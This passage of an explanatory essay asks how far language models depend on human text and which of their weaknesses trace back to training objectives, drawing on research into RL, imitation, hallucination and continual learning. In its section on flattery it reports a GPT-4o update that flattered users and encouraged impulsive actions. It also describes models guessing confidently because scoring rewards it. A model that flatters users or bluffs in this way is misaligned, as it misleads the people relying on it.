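The essay gives this forecast less support than it seems to. It mainly criticises researchers who write their own theories into a program, and language models contain very few such theories. Its success stories include speech recognisers that learned from huge sets of human speech. Sutton also accepts that prior knowledge and learning don't conflict in principle. He thinks they have conflicted in practice because researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in. A company that pretrained a model on text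 and then used most of its computation for learning from experience would avoid that mistake.

### Dependence and ceilings

If language models do owe their abilities to human minds, premise 3 of the argument from evolution is only half right. Selection for survival and reproduction may have been necessary to produce general intelligence the first time. But machine learning could still benefit, because text passes on much of what selection achieved, and copying general intelligence would be much easier than originating it.

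Copying human text might still let models approach human ability but not exceed it, which is a separate question from whether they depend on that text. A student who could never have invented calculus may go on to prove a theorem that her teacher could not. Conversely, the agents in Neural MMO learned without human examples, but learned only to forage, explore and fight.

### Can an imitator do better than the people it imitates?

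An imitator can do somewhat better than its sources, because different people make different mistakes. Suppose 40 out of 100 club players find the best move in a chess position, and no more than ten of the other 60 choose the same wrong move. A model that always plays the most common move will play the best one. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in a network trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000. It played at about 1500 when it chose its most probable moves. The effect disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1500, probably because their mistakes were less varied.

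This doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits. They argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. Rewards based on human opinion have a similar limit, since a system can't discover a better strategy if the person rating it doesn't recognise it as better. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure what happened, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

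Go provided a clean test of whether a machine needs human examples and whether learning from them limits its skill. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned to imitate expert players. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, was given only the rules. It began by making random moves and improved by playing against itself, and after three days it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted experts' moves better but played worse. AlphaZero then extended the self-play method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, where it beat the strongest existing programs.

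In these games, machines needed no human examples and went well beyond human ability. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the result made him feel vindicated, although it "could have gone either way". Karpathy objects that Go is essentially a harder version of noughts and crosses. A computer can simulate it perfectly, the rules determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games. Silver and Sutton largely accept this. They write that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world, and that training on human data produced much broader abilities.

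DeepMind's AlphaProof lies between the two approaches. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In this way it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Most leading language models are now also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a computer checks their answers to mathematics or programming problems and rewards the correct ones. Some researchers believe this only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. If they are right, reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond the abilities it gained from human text during pretraining.

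Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

chance of solving it within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a test with two problems, a pretrained model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, so its average for a single attempt is 16%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Reinforcement learning might raise its success on the easier problem to 90% and reduce its success on the harder one to zero. Its average for a single attempt would then rise to 45%, but it could solve only the easier problem, even with 256 attempts.

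Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. This held across several families of models and several kinds of task. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models were also reasonably likely to produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger model extended the range of problems it could solve.

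Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On an easier test, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On a harder test, it had sound solutions for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case.

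Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still consider guessing the main explanation. They counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024. This method can check far more solutions than a person could read, but it relies on a judging model with only 8 billion parameters, whose reliability they confirmed by hand on a sample.

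They also prove that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more common, provided that good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does. The proof assumes that some attempts succeed and others fail. It therefore explains how training strengthens good reasoning that a model already produces occasionally, but not how the model came to produce it.

That assumption matters because of how a common training method, known as GRPO, works. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a score:

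score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero (programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The model therefore learns nothing from a problem that is too hard for it to solve in any of the eight attempts.

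Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome the limit that Yue and colleagues found. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve and those it just failed to solve. They then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. So the limit isn't fixed, but it rose with a teacher's help, which suggests that these models still depended on others' knowledge.

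*New abilities from better steps.* New abilities are also hard to tell from old ones when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into reasoning that was absent before. EQU evolved in Avida in much the same way, through simpler operations that each earned a reward.

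The length of training may also explain some of the disagreement. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training first concentrates on solutions that are already likely, which narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Longer training may then strengthen less likely solutions and widen the range again. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that some researchers see the narrowing only in fields where pretraining was already thorough. Both sides could accept its other point, that reinforcement learning would be unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2 (2019).

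These experiments are better evidence that language models depend on human text than that human text limits how capable they can become. Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes, and pretraining on human text supplies them. From there, a model may be able to improve a great deal in small steps. Most of the published experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters and much less training than leading companies can afford, so they can't show how much improvement is possible.

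### Models that set their own problems

Even when a model learns from its own attempts, people usually write the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao (who also worked on Yue's study) and colleagues instead had a single language model invent programming puzzles and then solve them. For example, the model might write a short program and an input, then have to predict the output. A computer ran the program to find the right answer. In other puzzles, the model had to work out the input from the output, or write a program that fitted a set of examples.

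The model earned one reward for solving puzzles and another for inventing useful ones. The reward for inventing a puzzle was 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, except that a puzzle it never solved earned nothing. A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts would therefore earn 0.75, and one solved every time would earn zero. This kept the puzzles near the limit of the model's ability, much as a well-matched opponent does in self-play.

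After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model improved by about ten percentage points on average across standard tests of mathematics and programming. It slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people selected. Five months later, Karpathy told Patel that nobody had yet made language models learn by self-play, and suggested having one model set harder and harder problems for another. *Absolute Zero* had already done something very close to that, at least for puzzles that a computer can check.

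The "zero" in the title refers only to the problems. The model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human-written code and text, and larger models, which were more capable to begin with, gained more from the method. People had also chosen the programming language and the kinds of puzzle. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, raises this sort of objection to artificial training data in general. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he asks who would decide which data are worth generating if all the engineers went on holiday.

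### Training on data that nobody wrote

To test the dependence more directly, researchers have trained language models on patterns with no human content. In 2024, Shiyang Zhang and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a rule determines every cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some produce plain stripes, others what looks like random noise, and a few produce complicated structures that move and collide.

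The researchers trained small networks to predict how these patterns would develop, then tested how well the networks adapted to simple reasoning puzzles and to predicting chess moves. Networks trained on complicated patterns generally did better than those trained on simple patterns or on patterns close to pure noise. This agrees with the evidence from Avida that variety and structure in the surroundings matter more than what produced them.

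Later experiments measured how much such training helps with human language. In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues first trained a model on artificial strings of symbols in which every opening bracket had a matching closing one. The model then needed about a third less training data to predict English as well as a model without this first stage, probably because distant parts of a sentence can also depend on each other. In 2026, Dan Lee and colleagues used more complicated cellular automata, whose rules are small neural networks. They reported that training first on 164 million tokens from these patterns improved later language modelling by up to 6%, more than training first on ten times as much ordinary web text.

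So part of what a network gains from pretraining, such as the ability to track distant connections, doesn't have to come from human minds. This supports Karpathy's distinction between acquiring knowledge and acquiring general procedures. So far, though, that part is modest. All these models still had to train on human text afterwards to be useful with language, and the artificial data only made that stage shorter or slightly more effective.

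### Answers that people didn't already have

Human text does not set a strict ceiling on language models, since several results show that they can produce correct answers no person had found. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, tests each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Anyone can check this by working through the algebra. AlphaEvolve gets its results through a form of selection, but it selects for a score that people have defined.

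In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof that answered a question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 728 in an online collection. The question concerns when one product of factorials divides another. A separate AI system, Aristotle, turned the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. Lean's check is independent of both systems, but people still had to judge whether the formal statement captured what Erdős meant, since his wording was imprecise. Terence Tao, a mathematician who follows this work, noted that nobody had found the same result in the literature, though they had found similar results with similar proofs.

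These answers are new, but the methods used to reach them were largely familiar, as is true of most results by human mathematicians. They show that language models aren't strictly limited to what people already know. They don't show that a model could have found them without learning from human mathematics, and in both cases a computer could check the result. Progress beyond human opinion would be much harder to recognise and reward where no program can verify a claim, such as a new explanation in history or a better way to run a hospital.

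### People depend on other people's knowledge too

People also depend on human knowledge, so this dependence is not a special weakness of machines. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe most of their success to what they learn from each other. Patel raised one of Henrich's examples with Sutton. To live in the Arctic, a person has to know how to find a seal, prepare the bait, kill the animal and treat the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work all this out alone. People learn it by copying their elders, and occasional improvements accumulate over many generations.

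Henrich also describes John Franklin's expedition of the 1840s, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Inuit had lived in that region for centuries, but all of Franklin's men died. They had the same brains as the Inuit, and good equipment, but hadn't learned how to live there.

Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation a small addition to the prediction and trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. Earlier in the interview, Patel pointed out that no animal can go to the moon, and Sutton answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel's argument is stronger if the aim is to explain human-style general intelligence, because squirrels have the learning processes that Sutton considers fundamental but don't accumulate knowledge as people do.

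Unlike a model in pretraining, a young hunter who copies the technique badly soon finds out, because he comes home without a seal.

No one person could have invented seal hunting or calculus, but people collectively invented both, with no earlier intelligence to copy. People can even create a language when they have none to learn from. Deaf children in Nicaragua had only home-made gestures until they began meeting at new schools in the late 1970s, and within a generation they had developed a complete sign language.

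Language models haven't yet done anything comparable. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that they had no real equivalent of culture. As an example of what was missing, he described a model writing a book for other models to learn from. If each generation of models began to build on the knowledge of the last, they would still have started from human text, but they would depend on it less and less. Today's mathematicians similarly owe a good deal to ancient Greece but get most of what they know from later work.

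## Which weaknesses of current systems come from their training objectives?

Karpathy's contrast with animals predicts that language models will have uneven abilities, and they do. It is harder to tell whether the training objective causes a particular weakness, because the same failure might come from the training data, the network's design, or the fact that most models stop learning once people start using them. Experiments that change only one of these factors can separate the explanations, but they are rare.

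### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted how the training objective would affect a model before they looked for failures. They borrowed this approach from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food. Language models are trained to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

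One task of this kind is decoding a shift cipher, which means moving every letter back a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

Bayes' rule suggests how predicting text could lead to this:

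P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

An exact decoder gives every wrong answer a zero for the first factor, so it doesn't matter how common each sentence is. With a rough decoder, it does matter. Suppose the decoder gives the right sentence 0.9 and a similar wrong one 0.05. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the right one has a probability of only about 15%. If the right sentence is 100 times as common instead, the decoder almost never goes wrong.

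GPT-4 also did worse at rare versions of a task. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, which is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This weakness is at least as easy to explain by the training data as by the training objective, because a person who had only practised one shift would also be worse at another.

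OpenAI's o1 offered a partial test, because the company had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1's accuracy on the cipher was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

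The added objective therefore seems to have reduced the weakness without removing it. This is to be expected if o1 also went through a long stage of training on text prediction, as McCoy and colleagues think it probably did. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to rule out other causes.

More recent models still depend on familiar wording. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight leading models two sets of probability problems. The models averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on exercises with counterintuitive answers. People find such puzzles hard too, so the lower score needn't be a result of learning to predict text. Performance also fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised the usual wording of a problem without changing the mathematics. This drop is more telling, because it suggests that the models had probably learned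 some answers along with the phrases that usually come before them.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) likewise reports that failures persist even in seemingly simple cases. But for tasks with an exact procedure, McCoy and colleagues suggested a practical workaround in 2024. A model that can run code can write a short program to decode the cipher, and the program will work equally well on likely and unlikely sentences.

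### Confident guessing

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate a mathematical argument that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

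They compare two tasks. One is to produce a true statement. The other is to sort statements into true and false, when half are true and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

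Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. For a birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. If a model misjudges whether a statement is valid 10% of the time and δ is 0.01, at least about 19% of what it writes will be false.

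A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. According to a result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless at predicting text. So the errors come from fitting the text well with limited information. Kalai and colleagues stress that the proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time. Any system that learned the same range of text would face the same problem, whatever its design.

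That explains why a pretrained model makes false statements but not why later training leaves so many of them. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

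When OpenAI announced this work, it compared two of its own models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, because it almost never declined to answer. A newer small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined about half the questions. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. The two models differ in other ways as well, but the comparison shows that a model can guess much less and still answer nearly as many questions correctly.

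Other wrong answers come from the form of the input rather than from obscure facts that appeared only once in the training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3. As with "strawberry", the model receives tokens instead of letters, which makes counting the letters harder than it looks.

The problem remained in 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set records on important benchmarks but still had difficulty telling what it knew from what it didn't. Kalai and colleagues note that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from life outside school, where mistakes have consequences. A training reward can easily include a penalty for wrong answers without involving survival, so this observation doesn't favour the argument from evolution.

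### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a reward can cause a weakness, in this case sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. A model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

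An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting could lead training to reward flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

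OpenAI's safeguards also missed the flattery. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured it. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. This was an example of Karpathy's "commercial evolution", in which competition for approval selected for the weakness that the reward had already encouraged.

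OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and the company thinks several changes may have contributed. Its account doesn't include a test that removed each change in turn. Users' ratings can't be the only source of flattery, because in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models tended to repeat a user's stated opinions even before any reinforcement learning. People who write to each other often agree, so training a model to predict text could produce some of this behavior without a reward for approval.

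Perhaps for this reason, the experts Fortune (2025) consulted saw no easy fix and expected a full remedy to require substantial changes to training. Avena and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness. When they added a misleading suggestion to a probability problem, performance fell by up to 34%, and all eight models were affected.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall and causes tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

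The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using a small sample of correct answers. If the network had already learned something equivalent to Newton's law, that sample should have been enough.

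The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and compared the results with the true law:

true law: F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

one recovered formula: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This formula ignores both the planet's distance and one of the masses. Other samples of solar systems gave different formulas, all nonsensical. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. So the test could detect the law, and the network had apparently learned a collection of rules that worked for little besides predicting positions.

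Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, where earlier experiments had found a usable model of the board. Their networks often reconstructed the wrong board, but one that allowed the same legal moves. This was enough for the training objective, which was only to predict moves. What the networks had learned still helped with other tasks. After further training, one network judged which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical network that had never learned to predict moves.

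Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer the rival explanation for the orbits in *From Kepler to Newton*. They kept the goal of predicting positions but changed the network's input. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so an untrained network could not tell which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that even the trained network had only an imprecise map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces that depend on them.

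Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network that could see the last 100 positions now learned Kepler's description. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. When a network saw only the last two positions, the result reversed, and the probes could read the force almost perfectly.

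A standard approximation in physics explains why two positions have this effect:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse through a long stretch of the orbit. To predict well, it has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

Liu and colleagues show that design affects which mechanism a network learns, but they used an easier problem than the original experiment. Their planets all orbited identical suns, whereas the suns in the original experiment had different masses, and a network needs at least three positions to infer a sun's mass. They also found that networks given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately. The training objective therefore favoured Kepler's description, and the researchers got Newton's only by limiting how many past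 positions the network received.

The experiment counts against the idea that good prediction always leads to deep understanding, but selection for survival didn't give people that understanding either. People threw spears and caught fruit for tens of thousands of years without learning the law of gravity, and when Newton published it in 1687, he relied on Kepler's work and centuries of recorded observations.

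Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025 whose training data certainly covered Newton's law: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received a planet's path and ten of the forces, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of their answers were poor, though the test covered only five solar systems.

### Unfamiliar environments

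An animal that moves into new territory has to find out what is there and what it can do about it. ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games without instructions, tests a similar ability. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

Training objectives could plausibly leave models weak at exploring and at working out what the goal is, because pretraining involves no exploring and reinforcement learning usually sets a task with a stated goal. Early results on a benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026 seemed to confirm this. People can solve every environment in the benchmark, but the best model scored 0.50% at release. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

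Part of the early failure came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the standard set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and brief notes, and it lost the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI repeated the test on the public games, but let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%.

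OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, so it has an interest in the comparison. But ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's way of managing past reasoning. When Astra did little reasoning before each move, it scored 98.0% with this method and 17.5% without it.

ARC Prize still uses the standard set-up to compare models because this treats every company's model the same way, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That requirement is reasonable, but human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move. The higher score better indicates whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game, and the lower one shows how much it depends on the software around it.

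The benchmark also counts moves. Using OpenAI's method, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of moves even after models began to solve the games. The human players were ordinary members of the public. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because the score depends on moves as well as success.

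Models have therefore closed most of this gap in about six months without a survival objective. It isn't clear from the published accounts which part of training was responsible, and developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize also warns that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and always respond to a move in the same way. A real forest has none of these features, and an animal exploring one can't stop for a long calculation when it hears a predator.

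### Learning throughout life

A language model only temporarily retains what it learns from its notes and earlier reasoning. If it solves a game today, it will start the same game as a beginner tomorrow unless someone gives it the notes.

Companies could let each copy of a model keep training while people use it. They usually don't, partly because one fixed model is easier to test and can serve millions of people. Further training can also make a network forget what it learned earlier, a problem Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first. The loss measured only the new sums, so gradient descent changed parameters that the old sums depended on.

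This weakness does follow from the objective, and researchers can reduce it by changing the objective. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind added a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier tasks:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ importance × (new value − old value)²

The sum is over all the parameters, and λ sets how strongly the penalty protects earlier learning. If changing a parameter would barely affect performance on the old tasks, its importance is low and the network can reuse it for new ones. With this penalty, one network learned several Atari games in turn without forgetting how to play the earlier ones, although it didn't play as well as separate networks that each learned one game.

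Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, telling two kinds of picture apart in each. In one set-up, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a far simpler method achieves, although the tasks hadn't become harder. The researchers restored its ability to learn by regularly replacing a few of the least useful parts of the network with new random ones. They concluded that gradient descent alone isn't enough for continual learning, which also needs a steady source of variation.

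That conclusion gives some support to the argument from evolution, because mutation supplies new variation in every generation. But the researchers added the variation with a few lines of code, and nothing in the network had to survive or reproduce. The vulnerable network that Man and colleagues built is better evidence that having something at stake helps, at least in a narrow task.

Progress with language models is more limited. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its parameters by training on them. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages in sequence, it began to forget the earlier ones.

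Notes and summaries can make up for some of this. A model with a good record of a project can continue the work next week, much as Astra continued a game. But notes are a weaker substitute for the learning that makes a person better at a job after a year, because much of what an experienced nurse or carpenter knows would be hard to write down.

### Physical skill

In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec argued that it is easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. If he is right, the search claim is strongest for physical skill, which evolution has had the longest time to refine.

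Training on text does little to teach a language model such skills, because text describes how to tie a shoelace but leaves out the forces in the fingers. Robots can learn them from other objectives. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that a drone called Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. It had trained in a simulator, which rewarded it for moving towards the next gate and penalized it for crashing. The training took less than an hour on a desktop computer. The crash penalty is a little like a survival objective, but the designers chose it, as they chose the rest of the reward.

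The racing drone Swift was trained for only one task. Its human opponents could also fly at dusk or carry on after a collision, but Swift wasn't trained for either. DeepMind's table-tennis robot (2024) was similarly strong but narrow. It won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the most advanced players.

Household work is a harder test because every home is different. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot putting away dishes and tidying bedrooms in homes where it had never been. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from similar robots working in homes, which is roughly the time a toddler spends awake in five weeks. Most of the rest came from other kinds of robot and from the internet. The company found that performance in new homes improved as it trained the robot in more homes, which suggests that variety matters here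 as it did in XLand. The robot still made mistakes and could do only a small set of chores.

A shortage of data explains much of the remaining gap. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read without a break. Nobody has a comparably large record of hands performing tasks. Most robot hands also have far less sense of touch than human hands, and a different training objective cannot make up for missing sensors. As of 2025, no robot had come close to the range of things an ordinary person can do with their hands.

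### Which weaknesses bear the mark of the objective?

Flattery and confident guessing have the clearest link to what developers reward. For both, we can identify which score favoured the bad behaviour and how a different score would discourage it. The preference for likely text is also closely linked to the training objective, since researchers predicted it from that objective before they measured it. Reasoning and the ability to run code have since made this weakness less serious. The objective and the form of the input both contributed to the failure with orbits.

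Exploring new games is the weakness that has shrunk the most, though a defender of the breadth claim might have expected it to last. The largest remaining weaknesses are in lifelong learning and physical skill, both of which animals need to survive. This fits Karpathy's prediction, but it isn't strong evidence that machines need a survival objective to acquire these abilities. The improvements so far came from changes to the learning algorithm, more varied data and rewards for particular tasks.

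A survival objective might not cure the other weaknesses. Selection favors whatever works, and deception often works. Hoverflies, for example, have no sting, but many look like wasps, so birds leave them alone.
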